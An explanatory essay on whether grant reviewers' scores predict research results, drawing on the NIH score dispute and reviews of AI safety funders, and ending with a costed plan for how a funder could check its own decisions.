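A funder can compare its reviewers' scores with what the funded projects went on to achieve. Researchers call the strength of this link predictive validity. This is a harder test than checking whether reviewers agree, since they can agree and be wrong.

### Why results are hard to compare

Funders usually know little about what happened to the projects they rejected. If 80% of a funder's grants succeed, it may have chosen well, or the rejected projects might have succeeded just as often if funded. Comparing funded teams with rejected ones doesn't show which is true, because a team with £450,000 will normally produce more than a team without it, even if their proposals were equally good.

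Results are also hard to measure. Most studies count citations, which show how much attention other researchers paid to the work. A paper on a new jailbreak may collect hundreds because it is easy to build on, while a report that leads one developer to drop an unsafe method may collect none. Early citations can also mislead in AI safety, because researchers could ignore a theorem about debate for years before a developer needs it, or admire it from the start though no one ever uses it.

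### The dispute over NIH scores

The largest test in medicine is a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They left out rejected applications so that differences in results could not be due to some teams being funded and others not.

NIH turns each application's score into a percentile, where 0 is best. Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's past papers, past grants, experience and institution. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, typically produced 7% fewer papers and received 15% fewer citations. The number of high-impact papers was 19% lower, and the number of patents building on the work was 14% lower. The economist Lars Lefgren concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue",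 according to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

A year later Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores, so reviewers' distinctions matter within this range. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

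Both findings can be true, partly because of range restriction. Li and Agha's data included some grants with scores worse than 40, and it is easier to tell a 5 from a 45 than a 9 from a 14. The link between scores and results was also strongest among the best-scored grants. Li and Agha estimated that a grant scored near 0 would produce 0.05 more papers among the most-cited 0.1% than a grant scored near 10, enough to double the average number. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004.

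Li and Agha emphasise averages over many grants, while Fang and colleagues emphasise how well a score predicts the result of a single grant. In the reanalysis, each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 20, funding the best-scoring half instead of a random half would improve the average score by five points and gain about 48 citations per grant. That is about a sixth of the 291 citations that the average grant in Li and Agha's data received. But the standard deviation was 574 citations, 12 times the gain, so the score is almost useless for predicting how many citations a particular grant will produce.

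The estimated gain of a sixth is probably too high. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations per paper. With Li and Agha's adjustments, a five-point difference corresponds to a gain of about 8%.

Fang and colleagues go further and conclude that scores between 3 and 20 can't be used to identify the more productive grants, partly because they found no significant difference between grants with neighbouring scores. But with about 4,900 grants at each score, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two neighbours by about 12 citations, more than the 9.6 they were looking for, so the test could easily miss a real but gradual trend. Any such trend would still be small, and if they are right, NIH would lose little by drawing lots among the best 20%, as they suggest.

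Reputation may explain part of the link between review scores and later results. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the success of the very top proposals could reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency of researchers who already have grants and recognition to receive more. Adjusting for applicants' past publications reduced Li and Agha's estimate for citations from about 20% to 15%, so past publications explained only part of the link, though no set of statistics captures everything that colleagues know about a famous scientist.

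None of this evidence comes from AI safety, where an equivalent study would be hard to run. The correlation between scores and results in the reanalysis was about 0.09. A funder would need nearly 1,000 grants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, and AISI's Alignment Project made 60.

### Applicants just above and below the line

Applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off should be similar, apart from the money. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a study in which those just above it later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below. The winners had more resources for later applications, and some of the losers stopped competing.

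This kind of comparison shows what a grant does for a researcher, not whether reviewers can spot good proposals. If the applicants just above and just below the funding line were alike, the later gap in their careers came from the award. A funder checking its choices ten years on could therefore easily be misled, because its winners would have much better careers than the people it rejected even if it had chosen between them at random.

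The comparison also fails if staff use their own judgment to move proposals across the funding line. According to a US government report cited by Fang and colleagues, 13% of NIH project grants funded from 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the usual limit. Li and Agha found that the few grants funded despite scores worse than 50 did better than their scores implied, so the officers who chose to fund them may have known something the panel missed.

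Li's earlier study of NIH avoided relying on the funding line by using papers that were published too soon for a grant to have affected them. Many AI safety applicants are starting something new and would have no such papers.

### What AI safety funders have published

Besides Open Philanthropy's 2017 assessment of the Future of Life Institute's competition, several reviews of AI safety grants are public. They differ in who judged the grants and what counted as success.

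| Review | Who judged | Measure | Rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2018–2019 grants | One outsider | Success compared with expectations | Not included |
| Open Philanthropy's forecasts | Usually the staff who made them | Whether predicted events happened | Not included |
| Coefficient Giving's surveys | People in or near the field | What influenced their careers | No comparison reported |
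| Manifund's regrants | Manifund's own staff | Examples of good and poor grants | Not included |

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 grants from a fund that supports AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future. The grants totalled $803,650 and were at least two years old. He searched briefly for public information on each and judged that six had done better than expected, five as well as expected, three less well than hoped, and three had failed. He found very little about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The share of grants that met or exceeded expectations could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 74%, even if all his other judgements were right.

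When Sempere followed up on some grants, he found results that were unpublished or hard to find, so missing information was not a sign of failure. Visible results could also be hard to interpret. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received a $39,000 grant, and his average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere judged this better than expected but couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

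Grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better in his review. This could support giving more weight to track records, although a brief search may find more about people who have one. He set aside five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

Open Philanthropy has checked a larger set of its own judgements. Its staff can attach forecasts to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that they had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, of which 1,345 were due and 743 had been judged true or false. The forecasts cover all the causes Open Philanthropy supported, including farm animal welfare and global health.

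Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and the staff scored 0.217.

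Events mostly happened about as often as staff predicted. Those they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. Staff were weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Prieto reports that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, which may explain this. The people who made the forecasts also usually decided whether they had come true, and could have judged unclear cases in their own favor.

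Many of the forecasts concerned hiring, milestones or whether the funder would want to renew the grant. These help with managing grants but give little evidence of whether the work reduced any risk. Renewal is an especially poor measure. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* (2022), a forum user inferred from the lack of further grants that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed. Another pointed out that OpenAI had since become a limited-profit company with much better access to money, which would be a reason to stop funding even a successful project.

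Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has also surveyed people about their careers, partly to evaluate grants for bringing talent into the field. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that in 2023, 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding among their four most important influences. University groups received the most mentions, 82 from 329 people.

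That is reasonable evidence that these programmes matter to people who enter the field. But the survey covered people already doing such work or relatively likely to do it, so it can't show how many others attended the same programmes and went into other work. Some respondents might also have entered the field without help. To judge its choice of grants, the funder would need to know whether the programmes it rejected would have done as well.

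Manifund gives experts called regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to award to AI safety projects. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, discusses grants that Manifund considers great and others that fitted less well. His main example of success is Timaeus, a research organisation that Manifund's regrantors funded before its larger backers did. Early money may well have saved Timaeus months, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the regrantors are right. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) explains that Manifund can give bigger budgets to people who make good grants, so accuracy matters.

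The Alignment Project's awards are too recent for this kind of check.

### A follow-up a funder could afford

The need for evidence about which proposals were worth funding is growing as funders spend more. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Comparing grants made before and after the change could show whether the longer investigations improved its choices.

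A funder running a round the size of the Alignment Project's, with 101 full proposals and 60 grants, could learn more by planning the follow-up before it makes any awards. The costs below use the earlier guesses of £50 an hour and three hours per review:

| Step | Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Save every score and written forecast | A few extra minutes per review | Very little |
| Second panel | Three reviews for each of 40 proposals, then a two-day meeting of nine people | £25,000 |
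| Random awards near the line | Part of the normal grant budget | No extra grant money |
| Follow rejected applicants | £100 to each of 41 people, after two and five years | £8,000 |
| Outside grading | Two graders for each of 101 projects, after two and five years | £61,000 |

The total, about £94,000 plus staff time, is around 0.35% of the £27 million that AISI awarded.

Before the decision, reviewers should write forecasts for every shortlisted proposal, including those they want to reject. For the debate proposal, a reviewer might give a 60% chance that the search for counterexamples ends the project and a 25% chance that the team does the work within two years without the grant. Someone other than the reviewer should check the results. GiveWell has built a database of forecasts for its global health grants. It had 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and 198 of them had results when GiveWell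 reviewed them.

### Two panels and 100 proposals

Having a second panel review a sample of the proposals is the quickest check, because the funder doesn't have to wait for any research to be done. The second panel should see the same documents as the first but not the first panel's scores, and the sample should include strong, middling and weak proposals.

Suppose two panels each review the same 100 proposals, choose 20 to fund and agree on ten of them:

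| | Panel B funds | Panel B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel A funds** | 10 | 10 |
| **Panel A rejects** | 10 | 70 |

If both had chosen at random, each of Panel A's 20 winners would have had a 20% chance of also being one of Panel B's, so they would have shared about four:

20 × 20/100 = 4

Panels choosing at random would share ten or more winners only about once in 1,500 tries, so the two panels clearly respond to something in the proposals. They agreed on six more winners than expected by chance, out of a possible 16 (37.5%). Still, half of the winners would have lost in front of the other panel. The NeurIPS committees agreed about as much on finished papers.

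The panels also gave the same verdict on 80 of the 100 proposals, but panels choosing at random would agree on 68. A funder should therefore calculate how much agreement to expect by chance, particularly when it funds a large share of its shortlist. If two panels each picked 60 of AISI's 101 proposals at random, they would have about 36 picks in common.

One trial of this size is not very precise. The same panels might agree on 7 or 13 winners from the next 100 proposals. Their agreement also does not show that they chose the right proposals.

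Later results can help show whether the right proposals were funded. Suppose the funder follows Panel A's choices and funds ten projects that both panels wanted and ten that Panel B would have rejected. If outside graders later find the first ten better, Panel B's opinion contained useful information. All 20 teams had grants, so the money can't explain the difference. With only ten projects in each group, the gap would have to be larger than one standard deviation to show up reliably, so the funder would need to combine several rounds.

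### Learning from the proposals that lost

If a funder draws ten winners at random from 30 close proposals in each of five rounds, it can compare 50 winners with 100 losers, which is enough to detect a funding effect of about half a standard deviation. Funders can usually identify close proposals without much extra work. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund published a fictionalised list of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected.

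Tracking rejected teams also gives a direct estimate of *q*, the chance that the work would have gone ahead without the grant. If 15 of 41 rejected teams carried out much the same project anyway, *q* for those proposals was about 0.37. It may be higher for the funded proposals, since stronger teams find other money more easily. The funder should ask applicants for permission to follow up when they apply. It should also check public sources for those who don't reply, because people who gave up on the project may be less willing to answer.

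Old records could supply some of this evidence sooner. The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The 600 or so applications that weren't funded would make a valuable comparison group. But the fund is closing, as *Closing the LTFF* explains, so someone would have to preserve the records and determine what uses of them the applicants' consent allows.

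### Grading after two and five years

The outside graders should have no ties to the funder or the teams. They should not see the original scores or know which projects won grants, although papers that thank the funder will sometimes reveal this. After two years, they can judge whether the work was sound and answered its question. After five years, they can check whether developers, regulators or other researchers have used it, and whether it still applies to the AI systems then in use.

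Graders should distinguish bad funding decisions from bad luck. A project that tested a reasonable assumption about future AI and found it false may have been a good choice to fund. After grading the results, graders can read the original proposal and say whether a careful reviewer could have foreseen the failure.

Graders will disagree too, and this makes reviewers look worse at forecasting than they are. The correlation that a funder observes is roughly:

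observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of grades)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the funder will observe a correlation of only 0.25. With 60 funded projects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.47, so the funder could not tell from one round whether the scores were useless or fairly good. Several funders could get an answer sooner by using the same grading questions and combining their data.

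Sempere kept most of his individual evaluations private because a mistaken one could harm the person concerned and many grantees had taken worthwhile risks. A funder could publish totals for the grades and let independent researchers see the individual records in confidence. If it can't carry out the whole plan, it should at least save the scores and forecasts, including those for rejected proposals, since nobody can reconstruct them honestly once the results are known.
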